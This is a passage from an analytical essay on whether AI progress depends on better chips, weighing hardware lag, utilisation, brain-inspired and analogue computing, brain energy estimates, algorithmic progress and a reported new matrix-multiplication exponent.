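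Some delay is unavoidable because Nvidia has to make the chips in quantity, data centres have to install them, and a large training run takes months. Writing in spring 2025, Nesov expected models trained on Blackwell to appear in 2026, with two to four times the compute of the largest models then available. He thought training on its successor, Rubin, would begin in late 2026 at the earliest, and more likely in 2027. He adds in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that the first units of a new chip make sense for training, since there are too few to serve a flagship model to every user.

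His forecast for 2026 seems to have been about right. He had estimated that a training run suited to 100,000 H100s would use at least 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a LessWrong post, estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about four times as much, for a leading model of 2026, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. The increase may not be due to Blackwell, though, because according to 龙, Patel says Anthropic does almost all its pretraining, the main stage of training on text, on TPUs.

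The lag weakens Dettmers's argument that the improvements from scaling in 2025 "were not impressive", because the models of 2025 could not show what that year's chips would make possible. The faster progress of 2026 doesn't prove Fu right either, since METR did not trace it to faster growth in training compute.

The lag between improvements in chips and their benefits to models delays gains without adding to them. If chips stopped improving today, models would keep benefiting for perhaps two or three years from hardware that companies had already designed or ordered, and then those gains would end.

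### How many years the gains could buy

Fu and Dettmers debated on FirstMark's podcast in January 2026. According to the programme's description, each defended his essay's argument, but they disagreed less about software. Both thought AI agents were already worth using, and Fu thought the agents had become good enough to help write GPU kernels, which he considers some of the hardest programming.

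Dettmers's essay predates Fu's but already contains an answer to the case for unused capacity, which is that a gain developers can make only once soon runs out. The rough calculation below starts from Behemoth and shows how much this matters. Its factors are illustrative and are not Fu's.

| Change | Gain in training compute | Can it recur? |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation rises from 20% to 40% | 2× | No; even 100% would add only another 2.5× |
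| Training moves from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers | up to 2× | At most two more halvings |
| The cluster grows from 32,000 to 100,000 GPUs | about 3× | Yes, with more money and electricity |
| A new generation of chips replaces the old one | about 2× | Only if chips keep improving |

Together these give a factor of about 25. But the larger cluster comes from spending more, and including a new chip generation assumes the progress that Dettmers denies. The factor of two for that generation is Nesov's forecast of the 16-bit gain from Blackwell to Rubin. Without those two rows, the gain is fourfold. Half of that depends on 4-bit training, which needs chips with 4-bit circuits. *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes 4-bit training as close to 16-bit training in accuracy.

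The compute used for frontier language models has been growing fivefold a year, and at that rate a fourfold gain would cover about ten months of growth. At the slower pace that *model size scaling in 2023 2031* forecasts, a 15-fold rise between the 2026 and 2028 models, it would cover about a year. If developers reached 60% utilisation instead of 40%, the gain would be sixfold and would cover 13 to 16 months.

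Fu's fourfold gain looks larger when compared with hardware progress alone. Price-performance has been rising 49% a year, so a fourfold gain equals about three and a half years of better chips. In the earlier example, where budgets can grow 100-fold, developers would have 100 times today's compute if chips stopped improving, instead of about 370 times. A fourfold gain in efficiency would raise the 100 to 400, so the unused capacity Fu describes could make up for the whole loss, but only once.

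Even the fourfold figure may be too high, because it assumes that utilisation stays at 40% when the peak doubles again. Meta's utilisation fell when it moved from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, although it changed the design of its model at the same time. A developer could test the assumption by training the same large mixture of experts on the same chips, first in 8-bit and then in 4-bit numbers, and publishing the tokens processed per second for each. If the 4-bit run were nearly twice as fast and the model just as good, the two gains would multiply, as Fu's argument requires. If the speed barely changed, most of the new capacity would also be idle.

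## The view that AI needs a different kind of computer

The unused capacity that Fu describes could make up for a few years without better chips, but only once. Some researchers conclude that progress after that depends on hardware research, because more of the same chips would take too much energy. They object to GPUs mainly because of the energy they use to move data between memory and arithmetic units, and the efficiency of the human brain is their main reason for optimism.

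### A thousandfold gain in ten years

*AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) proposes making AI training and inference 1,000 times more efficient within a decade. The paper came out of a workshop sponsored by the US National Science Foundation. Its 30 authors work at universities and at companies including Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and IBM, and they include both people who build current AI chips and people who hope to replace those chips.

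A thousandfold gain in ten years works out at

$$1000^{1/10} \approx 2.0$$

per year, so efficiency would have to double annually. The authors expect faster progress at first. They predict a 100-fold gain in five years with high confidence, which is 2.5-fold a year, and the full 1,000 in six to ten years with moderate confidence. If it took all ten, the second five years would need only 1.6-fold a year.

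They get to 1,000 by multiplying a factor of 10 from algorithms and models, 20 from "silicon utilization and advances", and 5 from the efficiency of whole systems. They derive none of these numbers. The factor of 20 combines new devices, new chip architectures and better use of existing chips, so it is hard to tell how much the new devices have to contribute.

The paper puts utilisation in real deployments at 5 to 20% and sets a target of at least 60%, a gain of 3- to 12-fold. If a chip drew the same power regardless of how busy it was, better silicon would have to provide only the remaining gain of roughly 1.7- to 7-fold. Busy chips draw more power than idle ones, so the actual requirement is higher.

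The factor of 5 for systems looks ambitious too. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) estimates that cooling, power delivery and idle equipment multiply a data centre's energy use by 1.1 to 1.5. Eliminating all of this overhead would still leave more than a threefold gain to find elsewhere, for example in networking and scheduling.

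Multiplying the factors also assumes that they don't overlap. A 4-bit number format depends on both the model and the chip, so the same saving could easily appear under algorithms and again under silicon. The target is a 1,000-fold rise in "intelligence per joule", which the paper defines as useful capability or task performance per unit of energy. Without an agreed test of capability, two laboratories could disagree about whether anyone had reached it.

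The paper's timetable is a bigger problem for anyone who cites it as evidence that AI needs a new kind of computer. For the next two to five years, the paper forecasts better accelerators, more closely connected memory, chips built from several smaller pieces, and better compilers. It puts photonic accelerators, and wider use of analogue computing and arithmetic inside memory, six to ten years away. Most of its 100-fold gain would therefore come before the unconventional devices.

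Mamaluy and colleagues also describe a US Department of Energy roadmap with targets of 100-fold better energy efficiency in microelectronics in ten years (about 1.6-fold a year) and 1,000-fold in twenty (about 1.4-fold a year). *AI+HW 2035* has the same ten-year target for hardware, and its overall target is higher only because it includes a further factor of 10 from algorithms.

Mamaluy and colleagues make a more direct case for abandoning digital arithmetic. A digital circuit needs thousands of transistor switching events to multiply two numbers and add the result to a total, while some analogue circuits could do it with a few charge transfers. They estimate that today's accelerators use 10,000 to 100,000 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) per operation, and they want hardware that uses 1 to 100.

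That baseline looks too high for the newest chips. NVIDIA lists a 100-megawatt site of 40,000 Rubin GPUs at 160 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for training with 4-bit numbers. At those peaks, the site uses about 625 femtojoules per 16-bit operation and about 71 per 4-bit operation. Real workloads fall well short of the peak, but at its listed peak a digital chip already reaches the top of the range that Mamaluy and colleagues expect only from its successors.

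### The hardware lottery

Analogue devices may also look unpromising because researchers have spent decades choosing ideas that work on digital chips. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better.

Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers had the essential training method by the 1980s, but the processors of the time were badly suited to it, and most of the field moved to other approaches. She uses two experiments to show the difference that suitable hardware makes. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same job with two ordinary processor cores and four GPUs.

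The lottery may now favour neural networks at the expense of other approaches. Hooker's example is capsule networks, an image-recognition design that Geoffrey Hinton helped develop. Some of their steps don't reduce neatly to large matrix multiplications, so accelerators run them poorly. Building a chip to suit them would take two to three years and cost $30 million to $80 million by her figures, and few investors would pay that for an unproven idea. Chen and colleagues describe the same chicken-and-egg problem across the industry. SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, adds in a blog post that modern chips concentrate on the operations that matter most to commercial neural networks.

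Specialised chips therefore make one family of ideas efficient to run, but prevent researchers from testing others on equal terms. Dettmers observes that new architectures add little to the transformer. This may be because the transformer is close to the best possible design, but it could also be because it is close to the best design for a GPU.

Hooker's argument shows how the field could overlook a better idea, but not that such an idea exists. One way to check whether hardware is holding a design back is to compare it with others by the arithmetic and memory each needs for a given result, instead of by running time on a GPU. If a capsule network needed a tenth of the operations of a standard network but still ran more slowly, the chip would be the cause. New hardware for capsule networks would probably not be worthwhile if they needed just as many operations.

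### Mortal computation

Hinton (2023), who supervised the work on AlexNet, proposes a more radical change in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*. A digital chip uses energy to force each signal to a clear 0 or 1, and its manufacturer has to build it very precisely, so that the same program gives the same result on every copy of the chip. Hinton points out that a computer that learns what to do may not need this guarantee. It could use very low-power analogue circuits and learn to exploit the quirks of its own parts.

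He calls this mortal computation, because the knowledge works only in the device that learned it. Two analogue chips from the same factory differ slightly, so weights that suit one will give wrong answers on the other, and when a device fails, its knowledge is lost. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) describes the same trade-off, in which using a device's natural physics saves energy but lets manufacturing variations affect every computation. *Mortal Computation* (2023) adds that the hardware should be cheaper to make, and bases its case for energy savings on thermodynamics, including the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit. Present chips use far more energy than that limit, so the size of any practical saving depends on engineering.

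Mortality makes it much harder for devices to share what they learn. A developer using digital hardware can give thousands of copies of a model different data, average the changes to their weights and update every copy. Mortal devices can't do this, because a given weight has a different effect in each one. A device that reads 10,000 tokens a second would need about 32 years to learn from 10 trillion tokens by itself. It could also learn by imitating an older device's outputs, but Hinton calls this kind of education "a slow and painful process".

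Analogue chips are also hard to train. Backpropagation, the usual training method, needs an accurate description of what every layer did, and nobody has one for an analogue chip whose parts all vary. A learning method could instead nudge the weights and measure the effect, but this gets very slow with billions of weights. Hinton says backpropagation scales much better than any method yet found for analogue hardware. The hardware lottery may partly explain this gap, since *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* notes that some alternatives suit analogue devices well even though they may not compete with backpropagation on digital ones.

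Hinton concludes that large-scale digital computation is probably far better at acquiring knowledge than biological computation. His idea is therefore a weak argument for replacing the computers that train frontier models. The argument is stronger for inference, where a developer could train a model digitally, load it onto analogue chips and adjust each chip to correct for its flaws. The developer could still copy the model, but adjusting each chip takes effort and precision, which reduces the saving.

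### How many operations per joule does the brain do?

The brain proves that about 20 watts is enough for human intelligence. Turning that into a comparison with chips takes an estimate of how much computing the brain does. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, finds it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would be enough to match it, and more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be. At 20 watts,

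$$\frac{10^{13}\ \text{to}\ 10^{17}\ \text{FLOP/s}}{20\ \text{W}} = 5 \times 10^{11}\ \text{to}\ 5 \times 10^{15}\ \text{FLOP per joule}.$$

The figures for Nvidia's 100-megawatt site give 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP per joule in 16-bit numbers, 7 × 10¹² in 8-bit numbers, and 1.4 × 10¹³ in 4-bit training. The chip alone reaches about 9 × 10¹² in 8-bit numbers, based on the speed and power in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*. The site's 8-bit figure is probably lower because the site also has to power its network and cooling.

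The table divides the brain's efficiency by the site's. A value above 1 means that the brain is more efficient.

| FLOP/s needed to match the brain | Against the 4-bit peak | Against the 16-bit peak | Against 16-bit at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 10¹⁵ | 4 | 30 | 80 |
| 10¹⁷ | 360 | 3,100 | 7,800 |

If the lowest estimate of the brain's computing is right, chips are already more energy-efficient than the brain, but if the highest is right, the brain is still hundreds or thousands of times more efficient. The choice of estimate changes the comparison 10,000-fold, while the choice of number format and utilisation changes it about 20-fold. Uncertainty about the brain's power use matters much less, as the usual figures range only from 12 to 20 watts.

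The 10,000-fold range comes from three uncertain numbers, which Carlsmith sets out in a summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). A brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each carries an electrical pulse, or spike, roughly 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes cross synapses every second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each spike. One FLOP corresponds to multiplying by a weight, and the higher figure allows for more complicated chemistry.

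Neuroscientists could narrow down the first two numbers by measurement. The third depends on which details of a neuron matter to thinking, and nobody knows which do. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argues that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is more than enough. He points out that a laptop multiplies numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator, and he thinks that simulating neurons wastes computing in the same way. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the brain would be about three times as efficient as the site at its 16-bit peak and slightly less efficient than the site at its 8-bit peak.

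Other estimates are higher. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* cites an estimate of at least 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on 15 watts, but cautions against taking the comparison with digital computers literally. Some detailed models of single neurons suggest 10²¹ FLOP/s for a whole brain, though Carlsmith thinks there is less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than that.

He also distinguishes the computing that is enough to match a brain from the computing a brain does. He compares estimating the first to asking how many bricks it would take to replace a steel bridge. An engineer can answer that, but the steel bridge contains no bricks, and a better brick design might need fewer. A brain's "FLOP per joule" is the digital arithmetic per second that would match the brain, divided by its 20 watts of power. A better algorithm would need less arithmetic, which would lower the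 brain's apparent efficiency without changing the brain.

### Energy per word, memory and learning

Comparing brains and computers by the energy they use per word avoids counting FLOP. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) divides the brain's 20 watts by a typical speaking rate of 200 words a minute to get 6 joules per word. Language models running on Nvidia GPUs use less. But the brain's figure includes the energy for everything else it does while talking, such as seeing and keeping the body alive, and the comparison treats a word from a model as equal to a word from a person.

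The models also achieve this only by serving many users at once. Olin-Ammentorp approximates the energy per token as

$$E(b) \approx m + \frac{k}{b},$$

where $b$ is the number of requests in a batch, $m$ the energy each request adds and $k$ the energy of loading the weights. With one user, the chip pays all of $k$ for every token. A brain has only one user and still runs efficiently.

The likely reason is that a synapse both stores information and processes it, so the brain never has to load its weights from separate memory. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses can hold 59 to 590 terabytes, or roughly 3 to 30 terabytes per watt. NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site has 12 petabytes of HBM, or 0.12 gigabytes per watt. By these figures, the brain stores 25,000 to 250,000 times more per watt, a much larger advantage than any in the table above. But Byrnes thinks a person's learned knowledge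 is at most about 100 billion bits, or 12.5 gigabytes. If an AI had to store only that much, the brain's advantage would shrink to about fivefold.

A computer modelled on the brain, with memory and arithmetic combined, might still use most of its energy to move signals. The neuroscience paper *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* cites a finding that communication between neurons in the human cortex takes 35 times as much energy as computation.

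The brain also seems to need less energy to learn. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that a human body running at 100 watts uses as much energy in 25 years as it takes to train a model with 10 billion parameters. On Nvidia's Rubin site, at 40% utilisation and with 16-bit numbers, the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP training run in the earlier example would use about 120 times as much energy as those 25 years of human life.

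But the machine learns from far more text. If a person takes in 20 million words a year, 25 years of life use about 160 joules per word. The training run uses 10 trillion tokens, or about 5 trillion words, at roughly 2 joules per word. The person spends about 80 times as much energy on each word but less in total, because they need only one ten-thousandth as many words. The calculation ignores what people learn from sight and touch, but it still suggests that the brain's advantage in learning comes largely from a better method. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* also attributes part of the brain's efficiency to its algorithms, particularly its use of feedback connections to process sequences. If engineers worked out such a method, it might run well on GPUs.

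### Does AI need the brain's efficiency?

A computer can be much less efficient than a brain and still be cheap to run. If matching one brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's best guess, a machine at the Rubin site would draw about 1.6 kilowatts to do it, using 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation. That is 80 times the brain's power, but at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour the electricity costs 16 cents an hour. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the machine would need about 60 GPUs and $16 of electricity an hour, roughly comparable to an hourly wage. A single artificial brain would need more than a gigawatt only if the requirement were near 10²¹ FLOP/s. These figures exclude the price of the chips, and a model that needed hundreds of terabytes of fast memory would require many more GPUs.

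*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* makes the much stronger claim that superintelligence is impossible with present semiconductor technology because it would need more energy than civilisation can supply. The paper compares a 12-watt brain with Frontier, a supercomputer that does 1.685 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on 21 megawatts. Frontier therefore does 8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per joule, about a twentieth of the Rubin site's 16-bit figure, partly because its rating is for 64-bit numbers, which AI rarely needs. The comparison makes the problem look worse than it is, though the conclusion could still be right if intelligence takes far more computing than Carlsmith expects.

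The case for new hardware is stronger outside data centres. If a robot used its one-kilowatt-hour battery only for computing, it could run a 1.6-kilowatt computer for less than 40 minutes or a 20-watt one for 50 hours. It also can't batch its requests with those of other users, as a data centre can. Olin-Ammentorp expects brain-inspired hardware to matter most in such settings.

A convincing demonstration for data centres would run the same large model on a new device and on the best digital accelerator, get equally good answers from both, and compare the electricity each used. The total should include the energy used to adjust each device for its own flaws. If digital chips improved 1.6-fold a year, the rate the Department of Energy wants for microelectronics, they would erase even a tenfold advantage in five years, and a new device that took that long to reach mass production would have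 no advantage left.

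## The view that algorithms and spending matter more than better chips

Better chips of any design matter less if most AI progress comes from other sources. Sara Hooker, who described the hardware lottery in 2020, argues that it does in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, an essay disputing the belief that more training compute reliably produces better models. Other researchers think compute matters a great deal, but they attribute most of its growth to larger budgets, and much of the progress that compute doesn't explain to better algorithms and data.

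### Hooker's case against scaling

Hooker's main evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. Llama-3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B. Aya 23 8B, from the laboratory Hooker then ran at Cohere, outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. Her earlier paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) used both examples, along with two years of scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. It showed that a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best smaller model.

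According to a summary by the education site DAIR.AI, Hooker credits techniques that add little training compute, such as distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, and retrieval, which lets a model look things up. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* also reports Hooker's objection that scaling laws reliably predict only a model's loss in pretraining. Hooker calls the results on actual tasks "murky or inconsistent".

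Her examples don't isolate the effect of size, because the small models are also newer. BLOOM came out in 2022 and Falcon 180B in 2023, while Llama-3 8B and Aya 23 came out in spring 2024. Meta released a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3 on the same day as the 8B version, and the larger model was clearly better.

A model with few parameters can also take a lot of compute to train. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, against 3.5 trillion for Falcon 180B and 366 billion for BLOOM. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, Llama-3 8B took 7 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fifth as much as Falcon but nearly twice as much as BLOOM. A separate weakness of the leaderboard plot is that it compares the best small model with every large one, so the number of beaten large models would grow simply because people submitted more models.

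Hooker's evidence shows that developers have learned to get more out of a given amount of compute, but it doesn't show that extra compute has stopped helping. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the relationship between compute and performance has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. The report also supports her point about actual tasks, since OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as scaling laws predicted.

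She has since gone further, saying "Scaling laws are broken now" in The Indian Express' *Making models bigger won't get us far, AI must adapt like humans*. In Observer's *Sara Hooker Raises $50M to Challenge A.I.'s Conventional Wisdom* (2026), she predicted that no leading laboratory would quadruple the size of its model within a year. Laboratories rarely publish those sizes, so her forecast is hard to check. Her company, Adaption Labs, had just raised $50 million on the premise that efficient learning will beat sheer scale, though one of the directions she favours, more computing at inference, still needs chips.

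*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) makes the more limited argument that more compute keeps improving a model, but by less and less, so even a company whose compute grows exponentially faster than its rivals' ends up with little advantage. The analysis assumes that developers keep training on the same kind of text with the same objective, which is less true now that much of the progress comes from training models to reason.

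### Spending and cheaper computing

The growth rates from Epoch AI, fivefold a year for frontier training compute and 3.5-fold for its cost, also show how much of the growth came from spending. Compute is the money spent multiplied by the compute each dollar buys, so logarithms are the natural way to divide the credit:

$$\frac{\ln(5/3.5)}{\ln 5} = \frac{0.36}{1.61} \approx 22\%.$$

Cheaper computing therefore accounts for about a fifth of the growth, and spending for the rest. Over five years at these rates, spending multiplies compute by 525 and cheaper computing multiplies it by another 6, for total growth of about 3,100-fold.

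The calculation assumes that both growth rates describe the same models over the same years. It also counts anything that lowers the cost of an operation as cheaper computing, including smaller number formats, better utilisation and lower profit margins for chipmakers. Other figures for price-performance growth give similar results. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, cites 39% a year and calculates 42% from the prices of whole training systems, which would make the share 20 to 22%. Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year for chips alone would make it 25%.

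A more serious problem is that budgets depend on prices. If chips had not improved, each model would have cost more, and investors might have paid for fewer of them. In that case, better chips deserve more than a fifth of the credit, because they also made some of the spending worthwhile. Or companies might have spent more to make up the difference, as far as money, factories and electricity allowed. The split describes where the growth came from, but it can't be used to predict what would happen if one source of growth stopped.

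### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by the training compute it saves. If a new method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to match what an old method did with 10²⁵, it is ten times as efficient. Multiplying this gain by the compute a developer uses gives "effective compute", the amount the old method would have needed to get the same result.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviews estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. His best guess is tenfold a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50 times. Published central estimates, which mostly cover pretraining, range from about 3 to 20 times a year.

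The range is so wide because the data are poor. One method picks a level of capability, finds the models that reached it, and measures how quickly the compute they needed fell. Often only a few models qualify. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair to a full year gives an implausible gain of 5¹², or about 240 million times. Another method fits a statistical model to compute, capability and release date. One of Ho's papers did this, assuming that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and he concedes a critic's point that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

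Some direct experimental evidence also comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), in which Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han trained small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. They used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per training run and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer datasets made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain was only about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, whereas two independent gains would multiply to 44-fold.

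Beren Millidge argues for the importance of data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He compares Qwen3, a recent model trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, with the older Llama 2, trained mostly on random web pages. He suspects that Llama 2 is still better at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. Some measured progress therefore comes from choosing data that resemble the tests, though people also care more about mathematics than about old forum posts.

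Adding algorithms to the earlier split makes better hardware's share even smaller. The table divides the growth in effective compute, again on a logarithmic scale, for three rates of efficiency gain: the rate from Patel and Han's small experiments, a common published estimate, and Ho's best guess.

| Efficiency gain per year | Algorithms and data | Spending | Cheaper computing |
|---|---|---|---|
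| 1.57× | 22% | 61% | 17% |
| 3× | 41% | 46% | 13% |
| 10× | 59% | 32% | 9% |

Cheaper computing ranks last in every row, and whether algorithms or spending ranks first depends on which estimate is right. Even the lowest rate for either slightly exceeds the growth in compute per dollar.

### Falling prices for the same ability

Prices offer another way to compare algorithms with hardware. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens the model used. For models offering the best performance at their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

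To separate the causes, they look at open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Many companies can sell access to the same open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. If prices in the full sample fall faster than open-model prices, they attribute the difference to competition. They then divide the fall in open-model prices by the fall in hardware costs and call what remains algorithmic progress. The table gives the annual factors for GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems.

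| Source of the fall | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Algorithms | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Total fall in price | 5.3× | 11.7× |

The result is less certain than the close agreement on algorithms suggests. The 90% interval runs from 1.5 to 6.8 for GPQA-Diamond and from 1.4 to 7.9 for AIME. If the sample includes every open model, not just the best value at each price, the fall on GPQA-Diamond shrinks to 1.2-fold a year, which is less than hardware alone should have delivered. The authors think the developers of the other models had different goals, such as speed.

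The hardware factor comes from an Epoch AI article, not from the price data. The article's title gives a 30% annual improvement in performance per dollar, but the paper treats this as a 30% fall in cost, which is a slightly larger gain. With the smaller hardware gain, algorithms would account for about 3.5- to 3.6-fold a year. The algorithmic share also includes anything else that makes a model cheaper to serve, such as the better kernels and higher utilisation that Fu hopes for.

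Although answers have become cheaper, the cost of running the top-scoring model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because newer models are larger and reason at greater length. On GPQA-Diamond, the scores of the best-value models improved only about half as fast once cost was held constant, so some of the apparent improvement in software came from using more computing per question.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

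The splits above assume that algorithms and hardware are separate factors, so a better algorithm multiplies the value of compute by the same amount whether a developer has one chip or a hundred thousand. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that it fails for the most important improvements.

One study started with a small transformer and replaced individual components with older ones, measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. All the tested improvements together, including the move to transformers, gave a 7.9-fold gain in compute efficiency, although multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain from all algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023.

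To find the rest, the researchers trained transformers and LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. At a fairly high loss, the transformer was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM, and at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach, it was 29 times as efficient. The researchers estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold when they extrapolate to the large training runs of 2023, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Measured logarithmically, 88% of that gain comes from two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the switch to transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

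By one estimate, a decade of algorithmic progress might be worth a factor of 20 in a training run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP. Moore's law gives a factor of 32 over the same period. For someone with very little compute, hardware may therefore have improved faster than algorithms.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which old method serves as the baseline. In the paper's hypothetical example, a developer keeps using the same modern design but trains it with 4.1 times as much compute each year. The developer's efficiency appears to rise 63% a year compared with an LSTM, even though nobody has invented anything, but doesn't rise at all compared with an ordinary transformer.

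Those figures imply that the gain over an LSTM grows roughly as compute to the power 0.35. If the developer's budget stopped growing and compute rose only 1.4-fold a year as chips got cheaper, the apparent algorithmic progress would drop from 63% to about 13% a year. If chips stopped improving too, it would drop to zero. Crediting all of the 63% to algorithms would therefore overlook the contribution of spending and better chips.

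This weakens the claim that algorithms can replace hardware, and makes spending look more important. It also makes new ideas harder to find, because a method that works well only in a huge run may look mediocre in a small trial. But the evidence is limited. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the trend about five orders of magnitude beyond them, and a better-tuned LSTM might have scaled better. Ho points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

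Patel and Han suggest another way in which algorithms depend on hardware. They think newer model designs were valuable mainly because they made enormous training runs possible, by keeping them stable and fitting them into memory. This benefit barely shows up in small experiments.

### Progress with a fixed stock of chips

Algorithms would matter most if AI could improve itself without more hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a company with fixed compute and a fixed number of human researchers to examine whether AI progress could keep accelerating.

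In the model, progress has to meet two conditions. AI must take over research tasks quickly enough that people don't hold up the rest, and each chip must do more and more research. The second condition is the closer call. Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth into 0.92 log points a year, which is about 2.5-fold, and divides by the growth in research staff:

$$r_E = \frac{0.92}{0.86} \approx 1.07.$$

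A value above 1 means that doubling cumulative research more than doubles efficiency, which is enough to sustain the next doubling. A value of 1.07 barely meets this condition, and the plausible range for efficiency growth, about 1.5- to 7.5-fold a year, is wide enough on its own to put the value well above or below 1. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. Tadepalli also finds that learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

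The model includes only the chips that run automated researchers, not the compute needed to train new models and test ideas at scale. If many algorithmic gains appear only in larger training runs, efficiency would grow more slowly with a fixed stock of chips than it has in the past, and the ratio could easily fall below 1. Ho leans against expecting runaway progress for this reason, though he thinks better training data might get around part of the limit.

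### A faster way to multiply matrices

An algorithm that sped up matrix multiplication would seem to help every AI chip. The ordinary method takes about $2n^3$ operations to multiply two $n$-by-$n$ matrices, and decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that takes about $n^{2.25}$ operations for very large matrices, and outside researchers have since proved the result again. In November OpenAI added a proof that no method can have a lower exponent, with the exponent formalised in the proof checker Lean, as Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

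For matrices with 10,000 numbers on a side, $n^{2.25}$ is a thousand times smaller than $n^3$. But an exponent describes only how the work grows as matrices get larger. The actual number of operations is roughly $c\,n^{2.25}$, where $c$ is a constant that the exponent leaves out, and the new method wins only when

$$c\,n^{2.25} < 2n^3, \quad \text{or} \quad c < 2n^{0.75}.$$

For matrices 10,000 on a side, a typical size in large language models, $c$ would have to be below 2,000 for the method to save work. If $c$ were a million, the method would break even only at about 40 million on a side, and one such matrix in 16-bit numbers would fill 3.2 petabytes of memory. Programmers have never used the earlier record-setting methods because their constants are far too large.

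Counting operations also ignores the time it takes to move data. Fast methods typically replace some multiplications with additions of whole blocks. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two matrices, each split into four blocks, with seven block multiplications instead of eight, but more additions. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes about a thousand operations per number read, while adding them takes only half an operation per number. A GPU doing those additions would spend most of its time waiting for memory, with its specialised multiplication circuits idle. The additions also increase rounding errors, which matter more with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers.

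Inference for a single user would gain even less, because the time it takes to read the weights from memory sets the pace.

The proof that 9/4 is the lowest possible exponent also doesn't cap the speed of real chips, because a chip that uses half the energy per operation still halves the energy of the whole multiplication. For the new method to make AI faster, someone would have to turn it, or a simpler later version of it, into a GPU kernel that runs faster than Nvidia's own software on matrices of about 10,000 by 10,000, with the same number format and accuracy.

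## Are AI chips still getting better per dollar and per watt?

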